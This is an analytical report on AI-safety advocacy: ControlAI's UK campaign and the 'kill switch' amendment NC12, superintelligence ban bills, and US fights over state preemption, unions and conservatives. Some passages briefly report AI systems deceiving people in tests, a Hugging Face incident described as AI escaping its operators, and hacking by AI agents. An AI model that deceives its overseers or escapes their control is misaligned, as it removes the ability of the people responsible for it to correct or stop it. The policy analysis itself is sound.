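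This is one adviser's impression of the people who agreed to see her, formed when few voters were asking about superintelligence. Parties could still divide over the issue once a decision costs somebody money.

The list of supporters is cross-party and includes the former Conservative AI minister Viscount Camrose, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones and Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who is now a peer, as leading the effort.

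Parliament's records list 11 sponsors, besides its Labour author, for the amendment that the campaign later helped to draft: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent. Labour's 64 per cent and the Conservatives' 18 per cent almost exactly match their shares of the seats at the 2024 election, though with only 11 names the match could easily be luck. No Liberal Democrat or Reform UK member sponsored the amendment.

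Having supporters in several parties also protects a campaign when one party loses an election. The Conservative Environment Network, which recruits within one party, had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the Conservatives lost in 2024.

### How many of those briefed signed?

By May 2025, about 23 legislators had signed, one in three of those leticiagarcia had met. Friedman (2025) reports in *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* that the campaign passed 100 supporters in December 2025. By 5 May 2026 it had 125. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures.

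lgonza reports that the 125 signatures came from more than 160 meetings, but also that the conversion rate (the share of people briefed who then signed) was about 48.5 per cent. These figures appear to conflict, because 125 is 78 per cent of 160.

The figures are consistent once the people who signed without a meeting are excluded. The conversion rate covers only politicians who were not supporters before ControlAI met them, and it leaves out anyone who signed by email or before the meeting started. If all 160 meetings had been with new people, a rate of 48.5 per cent would have produced about 78 signatures, and the other 47 or so would have come without a briefing. But some of the meetings were probably with existing supporters, and the total includes a briefing for the prime minister's office, so the briefings may well have produced fewer than 78.

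It is not clear what persuaded the rest. ControlAI's mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them British, and the British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails. lgonza credits those emails with only 5 to 10 signatures. Some legislators may have signed after seeing that a colleague had, which would make their signatures an indirect result of the briefings.

The rise from one in three to nearly one in two may mean that the pitch improved. Some of it could also come from how responses were counted, since a legislator briefed in April 2025 who signed that autumn would have counted as a refusal in the first figure. Both rates also cover only legislators who agreed to a meeting. Those who ignored every email are probably harder to persuade, so another group using the same script should not expect to win over half of a parliament.

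### Was ControlAI unusually efficient?

lgonza compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and concluded that its recruitment speed was at or near the top, with fewer resources than any comparable campaign. As members of Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found, the evaluators are not independent. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft, and the article recommends giving ControlAI more money. They disclose the conflict and published their figures so that others could criticise them.

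Two of the eight campaigns recruited local councillors or voters, so they don't tell us much about Parliament. For the other six, lgonza's figures allow a simple calculation of signatories per month for each person doing parliamentary work:

| Campaign | Supporters | Months | Parliamentary staff | Supporters per staff member per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 | about 3 | 2.6 |
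| Zero Hour | 246 | about 66 | 1–2 | 1.9–3.7 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | about 12 | 3–5 | 1.5–2.4 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 | about 36 | 0.5–2 | 0.7–2.8 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 | 42 | 10–20 | 0.5–1.0 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 180 | 3–5 | 0.1–0.2 |
| Results UK | 375 | 480 | 6–8 | 0.1 |

Zero Hour, which campaigns for a Climate and Nature Bill, is the closest match to ControlAI. Both are small and ask parliamentarians to back a specific position in public. ControlAI's 2.6 falls in the middle of Zero Hour's range, so ControlAI is not clearly more efficient on this measure. Zero Hour did better if it really had only one person on parliamentary work.

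But Zero Hour's parliamentary staff had a lot of unpaid help. Most of its team of about 15 are volunteers, and more than 75,000 registered supporters can press their own MPs. Dividing by everyone on the team instead gives ControlAI 0.5 to 0.9 signatories per person per month and Zero Hour about 0.25. This understates ControlAI's rate, because many of its 9 to 15 employees work on publicity or other countries. It also understates Zero Hour's, because a volunteer may give only a few hours a week.

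Averages can also make a young campaign's pace look better than it will remain, because such campaigns recruit the most sympathetic people first. ControlAI's first 100 signatures took about a year, or roughly eight a month. The next 25 took almost five months, or five a month. The later rate is about 1.7 a month per adviser, slightly below the bottom of Zero Hour's range. By then the advisers were also helping to draft legislation, so the slowdown may not mean that the pitch had become less persuasive.

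lgonza's best argument is that ControlAI had a harder subject. When Zero Hour started, Parliament had already passed a Climate Change Act and declared a climate emergency, while almost no legislator anywhere had signed anything about extinction from AI. A new subject takes longer to explain. But it can also be easier to sign up to, since no party has a line on it and no constituent has complained. lgonza rates both campaigns' requests as equally demanding, which is generous to ControlAI. Zero Hour asks MPs to back a particular bill, and ControlAI's statement asks a government to do what it has already promised.

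ControlAI was good at recruiting, then, particularly for a group with no contacts and an unfamiliar cause. The figures don't support calling it exceptional.

These figures also don't show whether signatures change the law. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask looks mediocre on signatures per staff member, yet about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for it, more than 100 organisations joined, and the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch. The campaign succeeded because ministers took up its bill, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. Most of the campaign's 412 MPs had only signed a parliamentary motion, which is a smaller commitment than ControlAI asks for.

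### The "kill switch" amendment

After the briefings, the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. On 18 March, Alex Sobel, the Labour backbencher who later introduced ControlAI's bill, tabled the first proposed legislation, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill known as NC12. He had drafted the amendment with ControlAI's input.

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would have let ministers order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one. A minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that important computer networks had been compromised, that an AI system had contributed, and that the result could be catastrophic, for example through severe, large-scale harm to human life. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment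 and hold regular drills. The minister would have had to explain the decision to Parliament within seven days, and the owner could have gone to the High Court.

Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* quotes Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, saying the power would also help if someone were developing superintelligence in Britain. But the text covers AI systems that are available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. It apparently excludes the case ControlAI fears most, a system still in training that only its developers can use. NC12 did require the government to report every six months on possible causes of an emergency, including superintelligent AI.

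Comparing the amendment's sponsors with the signatories of ControlAI's statement is a useful check on whether signing led to further action. If Sobel and his 11 co-sponsors had all signed, they would be about a quarter of the statement's supporters in the Commons. The other supporters may never have heard about the amendment, or may have thought it a bad idea.

The Commons debated NC12 and many other amendments on 16 June, as Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records. Ministers had not endorsed NC12, and it did not get into the bill. An amendment that ministers oppose has little chance when the government has a large majority. Another amendment, which proposed a strategy on digital sovereignty, lost by 77 to 255 that day, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

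Lord Clement-Jones then proposed a similar power in the Lords. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that he called it a "vital safety net" for use only as a last resort. The government rejected the idea in September. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere.

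That objection is reasonable if the model runs abroad, but much weaker if the attack comes from a data centre in Britain, where switching off the machines would at least stop that attack.

### From regulation to a ban

On 8 September, Sobel introduced the bill that ControlAI had drafted. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill would ban superintelligence, defined as any AI system that can seriously damage British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities. Ministers would also have to monitor and restrict precursors, meaning the resources and technologies that could help someone build such a system.

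Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the group included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service and members of the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties.

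This letter is better evidence of commitment than the 125 signatures, because its signatories backed a specific ban that the government does not support. If all of them had come from the 93 Westminster supporters the mild statement had in May, about three-quarters of that group would have moved from asking for regulation to asking for a ban. The real share is probably lower, since new people had joined. The mild statement may still have been a useful first step, because it gave ControlAI a list of people to ask to back a ban.

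The Hugging Face incident in July probably also helped, because it gave legislators who read the letter in September a real case of AI escaping its operators.

The government called the bill the wrong approach. Its second reading was scheduled for 13 November, but according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to progress much further without government support.

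Ministers began to act on 19 October, when they tabled an amendment to the cyber bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes what is probably the same clause as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Any ban would need inspection powers, though the clause is not itself a ban.

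Burnham later told a committee of MPs that he would use the G20 presidency to seek an agreement that lets people intervene when AI systems go wrong. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reports that Ben Lake, who had co-sponsored NC12, led a Commons debate on emerging AI risks on 19 November.

Burnham's pledge resembles part of what the 70 legislators had asked for, and it is the closest the campaign has come to a result at the top of government. It is hard to say how much credit ControlAI deserves. By then the prime minister was also dealing with a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he thought had probably involved AI tools, and the AI Security Institute had just written to warn him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Either might have been enough to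 prompt the pledge. The campaign probably helped most by giving dozens of parliamentarians a proposal they could present when ministers became worried.

### The meetings that ControlAI did not get

lgonza counted 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry and its allies. Of these, 314 took place at the science and technology department, or about five a week. Industry voices there outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for all non-industry voices combined.

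The records don't show who persuaded whom. They also leave out informal contacts and meetings with ministers' special advisers, so the true number is higher. ControlAI has also briefed the prime minister's office and given it a full draft bill. But a minister who hears from the industry every day will have its objections ready when a backbencher proposes an amendment.

A commenter on leticiagarcia's post worried that if a small group could win over legislators as easily as she had, lobbyists with more to offer should be able to win over more of them. The worry has some merit, because a person who formed a view in 45 minutes may change it just as quickly. However, the legislators she briefed had often heard from technology companies already and found it refreshing to hear from somebody else. A vote that puts them at odds with their party leaders will make it clearer whether their support lasts.

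### Canada, the United States and a letter to DeepMind

ControlAI has also used this method abroad. In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, or about 11 a month, compared with roughly three meetings a month for each adviser in Britain. The Canadian meetings led to several hearings on superintelligence, according to lgonza. In the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period, with slightly more than one full-time post. Most of the American meetings were with staff, who cannot sponsor bills.

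These numbers show that cold contact gets meetings in other countries too, but lgonza gives no conversion rate for either country, so we can't tell from them what the meetings achieved. The Canadian hearings are more encouraging than a meeting count because a committee had to set aside time to hold them.

In August 2025, PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed by 63 British politicians. The politicians accused the company of failing to keep its public commitments on AI safety. Google had not given the government's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to test before release.

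A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK believes its letter was at least part of the reason. The timing fits, but there is no other evidence. Google may have planned to provide access anyway, the institute may have pressed for it in private, and a TIME article about the missing access may have embarrassed the company more than the signatures did.

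The letter seems to have been useful to PauseAI UK in any case. Several of the MPs who signed it spoke that December in a parliamentary debate on AI safety. The group had proposed the debate and drafted some of the speeches. It spends about £100,000 a year on all its work. Because the politicians had complained about one commitment that Google had broken, anyone could check whether the company kept it the next time.

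## Working with Republicans and Democrats in the US Congress

It is easier to unite people against a bill than behind one, because supporters have to agree on a text and on every later change to it, while opponents only have to agree that the bill is bad. This largely explains why advocates, unions and conservatives helped win one fight over AI in Congress by 99 votes to 1, while AI bills with sponsors from both parties have waited more than a year for a vote.

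### The fight over the state moratorium

In May 2025, the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The clause's Republican backers wanted to spare companies from complying with fifty sets of rules. Putting it in this bill improved its chances, because the Senate can pass a budget bill of this kind with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes, and few Republicans wanted to vote against Trump's main piece of legislation.

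State officials from both parties objected to the moratorium, which would have frozen their states' laws without replacing them. Forty attorneys general and 17 Republican governors signed letters against it. Child-safety groups feared losing state rules on chatbots and fake sexual images of minors. Safety advocates such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted to protect bills on catastrophic risk then moving through the California and New York legislatures.

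The AFL-CIO and 32 national unions asked senators to remove the clause because it would ban state laws that protect workers' rights, jobs and safety from AI. The list of signatories, published by the Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, includes unions of nurses, actors and car workers. It also includes unions of electricians, boilermakers and elevator constructors, which might well oppose a bill to slow the building of data centres because, unlike defending state laws, it could reduce their members' work.

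Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, probably did more than anyone else to decide the outcome. Her state has a large music industry and passed a law in 2024 against AI imitations of performers' voices. In late June she made a deal with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the push for the moratorium. The deal would have cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, provided those laws did not put an undue burden on AI. Critics pointed out that companies could use that condition against almost any law.

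Blackburn dropped the deal a day later, saying it could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, in moving to delete the whole clause. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it on 1 July (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

The 99 votes to delete the clause overstate the opposition to it, and not all of them were votes for regulating AI. Cruz himself voted for deletion, since by then the clause was lost and defending it would have gained him nothing. The opponents needed only four Republicans for a majority, because Democrats and their independent allies already had 47 of the 100 votes.

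Blackburn's deal could also have split the coalition. Musicians and parents would have kept their state laws, while unions and safety advocates would have got nothing. This is very close to the trade that Leicht warns about. The deal failed largely because its exemptions were badly worded, and the next offer might be worded better.

### Preemption after the vote

Republicans tried again that November, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025), but Congress did not pass their proposal. On 11 December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" laws. Because an executive order doesn't need a vote in Congress, the coalition that had just beaten the moratorium could not stop it by lobbying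 wavering senators.

The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has consistently argued this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He says the same about a policy statement the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026, under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

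But pressure can work without a court ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the Colorado law, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any judge had ruled. EPIC says the replacement drops important safety and testing requirements.

The White House also opposed a Republican bill in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a state representative who used to work at Google, wanted large AI developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and face lawsuits if they punished whistleblowers. In February 2026, the White House told a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent. The bill died in the state Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. Many things can decide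 a primary, but defying the White House on AI did not prevent him from winning this one.

In Congress, the moratorium has become narrower. A draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have overridden state laws on AI models for three years while preserving laws on how people use AI. In return, developers would have had to publish plans for catastrophic risks and submit to independent audits, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers wrote to oppose the three-year moratorium.

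When Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill in July as the FRONTIER Act, they narrowed its preemption of state laws to risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. These are also the main subjects of state laws on catastrophic risk, so the change helped unions and parents more than it helped safety advocates. In November, Trahan proposed replacing the clause with "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it protects people more than the federal one.

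Companies have a reasonable argument for one national rule. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, points to state laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do it. He says such conflicts are especially expensive for small firms, as Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). His group's claim that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 is less convincing, because about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, an estimate that depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast firms would adopt AI.

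Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft from September 2026 that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government stop the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. An advocate who cares only about extinction might accept this, since she values a power to block models more than a state transparency law. A union that relies on state workplace rules might lose them and get little in return. The two could therefore oppose a bare moratorium on state AI laws together but disagree about this draft.

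### Bills with sponsors from both parties

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a sponsor from each party is close to a requirement. These five bills are very different in how much they ask of companies:

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main requirement | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Federal assessment and monitoring of advanced AI | Sponsors asked for a vote in September; none held |
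| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Warner (Democrat), Hawley (Republican) | Quarterly reports on AI layoffs | Not passed |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (Republican), Murphy (Democrat) | Liability for hacking by AI agents | Announced in October |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Safety transparency, audits and incident reports | Trahan rewriting it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban on superintelligence and pause on advanced AI | In committee |

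A bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the Department of Energy run a programme to evaluate advanced AI, which developers would have to join before releasing their systems. The bill addresses the fear of losing control of AI better than most, because government testers could look for that risk. In September 2026 the two senators told congressional leaders that the recent hacking by AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

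Solender reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) that several other cross-party proposals gained attention that month. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, promoted a bill requiring AI companies to build in a "kill switch" that a person can activate. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Solender notes that Congress tends to pass large cross-party laws after a crisis, as it did on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns after the pandemic and the January 6 attack. The Hugging Face attack led to bills, but the House left for a six-week recess without voting on them.

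Mark Warner's more modest bill with Hawley would require large employers and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how AI has affected jobs, including layoffs, and the department would publish the results. Warner's reason, quoted in Maruccia's *A new bipartisan bill would force companies to reveal how AI is*, is that good policy needs good data. The bill would not slow AI, but a union could use the results to see which employers are cutting jobs.

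Warner has also tried gentler versions. He and Hawley led a letter from nine senators, five Democrats and four Republicans, asking the government's own statistical agencies to collect more data about AI and work, according to Hampton Roads Messenger's *Bipartisan Senators Push for Federal Data on AI*. Warner and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, then introduced a bill that would let companies choose whether to submit data. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported that bill, as FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* reports. Their support is easy to understand, since a company planning large layoffs could choose not to take part.

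### The bill to ban superintelligence

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing such systems and get approval before releasing them to the public. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Senator Bernie Sanders's office lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals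 and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

The sponsors changed the definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. The early summary from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A hostile lawyer could argue that existing chatbots already do that. The September version, as Common Dreams quotes it, covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. This definition is better, though someone would still have to decide what counts as most domains.

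Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that another clause of the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans. Leading models have already deceived people in tests such as those that ControlAI shows to British legislators, so the clause could outlaw some AI that companies sell today, depending on how officials read it. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. This threshold, which GPT-4 had probably passed by 2023, is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act.

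So the advocate from the earlier example, who wants superintelligence forbidden until developers can control it, should not assume that this bill matches her position. Its ban has no such condition, and the bill also includes a pause and a new department that she may not want to defend to a Republican.

Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". The group had endorsed Warner and Budd's voluntary jobs database. Staying out of the ban campaign probably helps the group work with Republicans, but the bills it can then support would do much less than a ban about the danger it describes.

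The main value so far of Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence may be that it puts a prohibition before Congress. Its lead sponsors are both on the left, and the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* considered it unlikely to pass in a Congress that could not agree on weaker rules. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

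### Which bills the unions backed

Unions have been much less visible in supporting these bills than they were in opposing the moratorium. In April 2026, the presidents of the AFL-CIO, the United Auto Workers and the two largest teachers' unions joined Sanders at a press conference on AI. They came to warn about jobs, according to Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) quotes Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO calling a race "with no guardrails or protections for people" reckless.

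That would seem to make them natural allies for his ban, but the announcement from Sanders's office on 3 September named no union. The endorsements the sponsors publicised on 23 September came from experts and employees of AI companies. Hampton Roads Messenger's *Warner, Budd Introduce Bill to Study AI Impact, Guide Lawmakers* shows that Warner and Budd's list of supporters contains no union either.

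The day after the ban bill appeared, two large unions, the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, praised a different bill, Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). It would tax large technology companies to pay for an AI fund that helps workers train for new jobs. Randi Weingarten, who leads the teachers' union, had stood with Sanders in April. Kelly's bill would benefit her members even if superintelligence is never built.

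Unions may still support rules on the most powerful systems. The Economic Policy Institute published a joint letter in which the AFL-CIO, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, among many others, asked Congress for a strong federal framework on AI. But a request for a framework is less specific than a bill. An advocate who wants a union to support a particular bill should ask what the union's members would get from it before the sponsors finish writing it.

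### Why some conservatives want limits

Parents can object to a chatbot they think is harming their child without having a theory of superintelligence, and Blackburn gave children as one of her reasons for abandoning the moratorium deal. Religious conservatives can go further and argue that if God made human beings in his image, a company that tries to replace them, or sells a lonely teenager a machine as a friend, is doing something wrong even when the product works.

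Conservatives who believe in states' rights do not want Washington to override laws that their own legislatures passed. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", though he would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This position is useful to safety advocates because it gives Republicans a reason to oppose preemption and still support federal rules on the most powerful AI.

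Of conservatives' reasons for concern about AI, distrust of technology companies is the closest to the left's. In Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, Donald Kendal of the free-market Heartland Institute writes that he was surprised to share nearly all of Sanders's fears. Kendal spent years fighting what he saw as censorship by large platforms, and he does not want their owners to control AI as well. Sanders has used this overlap, and in September he attended the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI, alongside Steve Bannon.

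They disagree about who should hold the power instead. Kendal is reluctant to call for any regulation and worries that officials would write their own politics into AI systems. A new cabinet department with the power to approve every advanced model is close to his worst case. It could also look dangerous to a Democrat, because Trump would choose its first head.

Hawley avoids the problem by relying on courts and prosecutors. His bill with Chris Murphy of Connecticut would make developers liable for failing to take reasonable precautions if they knew, or had reason to know, that an AI agent could hack. People who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage would be liable too. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes his principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". He told the same hearing that he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence.

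Liability appeals to the left as well. Trahan has drafted a separate bill to make developers liable when AI does something that would be illegal for a person. This could work well for ordinary hacking, because there will be a victim and a company to sue. It is much weaker against extinction, since no court could compensate anyone afterwards. It would help there only if the fear of smaller lawsuits made companies more careful in general.

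Hawley also rejects an antitrust exemption that some advocates want. Several AI executives have asked for one so that they can coordinate on safety, and he answered "no, no, no". If companies could slow down only by acting together, an advocate would have to explain to him why this agreement between large firms was not the collusion he has always warned about.

### China and the case against slowing down

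House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. His warning is part of a wider Republican argument about China, which people can accept without dismissing the risks of AI. If advanced AI determines which country is strongest, and American companies stop developing it while Chinese ones continue, the United States gives up the lead and the world gets the dangerous technology anyway.

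Trump called the idea that AI will take over the world and destroy humanity a "hoax", and said that China had no intention of standing in AI's way. At the United Nations he promised to encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. The signatories of the "Humans First" letter had appealed to him directly in May, but nothing he said in September suggests that they changed his mind.

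Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan also distrusted the Soviet Union and still negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. His bill would direct the government to seek a worldwide ban. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards. These are sensible aims, but the bill would pause American development before China had agreed to anything, whereas Reagan did not disarm before he had a treaty. Casar acknowledged that people in the industry and elsewhere object to pausing first.

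A stronger reply, at least on superintelligence, is that the winner of the race would gain power over everyone else only if it could control what it had built. If nobody can, China's superintelligence would be as dangerous to China as to the United States, and neither country would gain by getting there first. This argument depends on the advocates being right about control, and it does little to defend a pause on weaker systems that armies and spies could use safely.

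The administration argues that if American companies slow down, China could catch up. It has weakened that argument by approving the sale of chips that China needs to catch up. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell one of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

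Members of both parties noticed, especially after a spy scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive that autumn. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, want Congress to have more say over chip exports. Another bill would make chipmakers track where their most advanced processors go, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Trump needs to sign that bill because he wants the money in it. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Steinhauser put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing as high as 65 per cent.

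Chip controls are the clearest case where fear of China has helped Republicans and Democrats agree on legislative text. The controls would leave American companies free to build superintelligence. But they might make a later slowdown easier to defend, because China would be further behind and trackers on chips could help inspectors check compliance with an international agreement.

Some people on the left have a different objection. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, ask why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws, and suggest that AI companies may want a slowdown because they are burning through so much money. Existing laws against hacking can punish some of what AI agents have done, but they don't require anyone to test a model before training the next one. A company that wants a slowdown to save money could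 still be right about the danger.

### What the Democratic win changed

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and from January will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats plan many new bills on AI systems and data centres.

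The new majority can immediately decide which bills get a hearing and demand documents from companies. Democratic committee leaders have already asked five AI developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that oversight will come first and that Congress is now far less likely to preempt state laws. The executive order and the Justice Department's lawsuits remain, because Trump is president until January 2029.

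Democrats still need Republican votes to pass a law. They need four Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate, and if Trump vetoes a bill, they need 11 in the Senate and about 31 in the House to override him. The advocates beat the moratorium because a few Republican defections were enough to stop it. Now 41 senators, or the president alone, can stop the advocates' own bills in the same way.

Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would let stricter state laws survive, which should please state lawmakers, unions and many Democrats. It also adds disclosure and audits for AI that helps to build its own successors, which matters to people worried about loss of control. But Obernolte has not yet signed on to the changes, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without him. The better bill could then pass the House but stall in the Senate.

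Democrats are also divided. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between members who wanted a compromise with Republicans and members who wanted sweeping rules. Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against it to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

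The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House may be a more promising place for advocates to start. It has more than two dozen members and three chairs, two Democrats and one Republican, Moran. The members plan to help write AI bills and to work out what went wrong when an AI system fails. Advocates can therefore talk to people from both parties before a bill's text is fixed, and find out in time whether a clause will lose the fourth Republican senator's support.

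## Finding common ground with unions

American unions mostly want to limit how employers use AI day to day. The AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions with nearly 15 million members, launched its first full AI programme on 15 October 2025, according to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025). Its principles do not mention superintelligence, but several would be useful to someone worried about loss of control. An advocate who has read them can therefore open a meeting with something the union already supports.

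### What the AFL-CIO wants

The AFL-CIO's *Introduction* to AI in the workplace explains eight principles. In short:

1. Employers should negotiate with unions before introducing AI, and give notice before it costs anyone a job.
2. Employers should test AI before and during use, have a human review its decisions, and leave whistleblowers alone.
3. AI companies should get consent from creative workers, and pay them, before training on their work.
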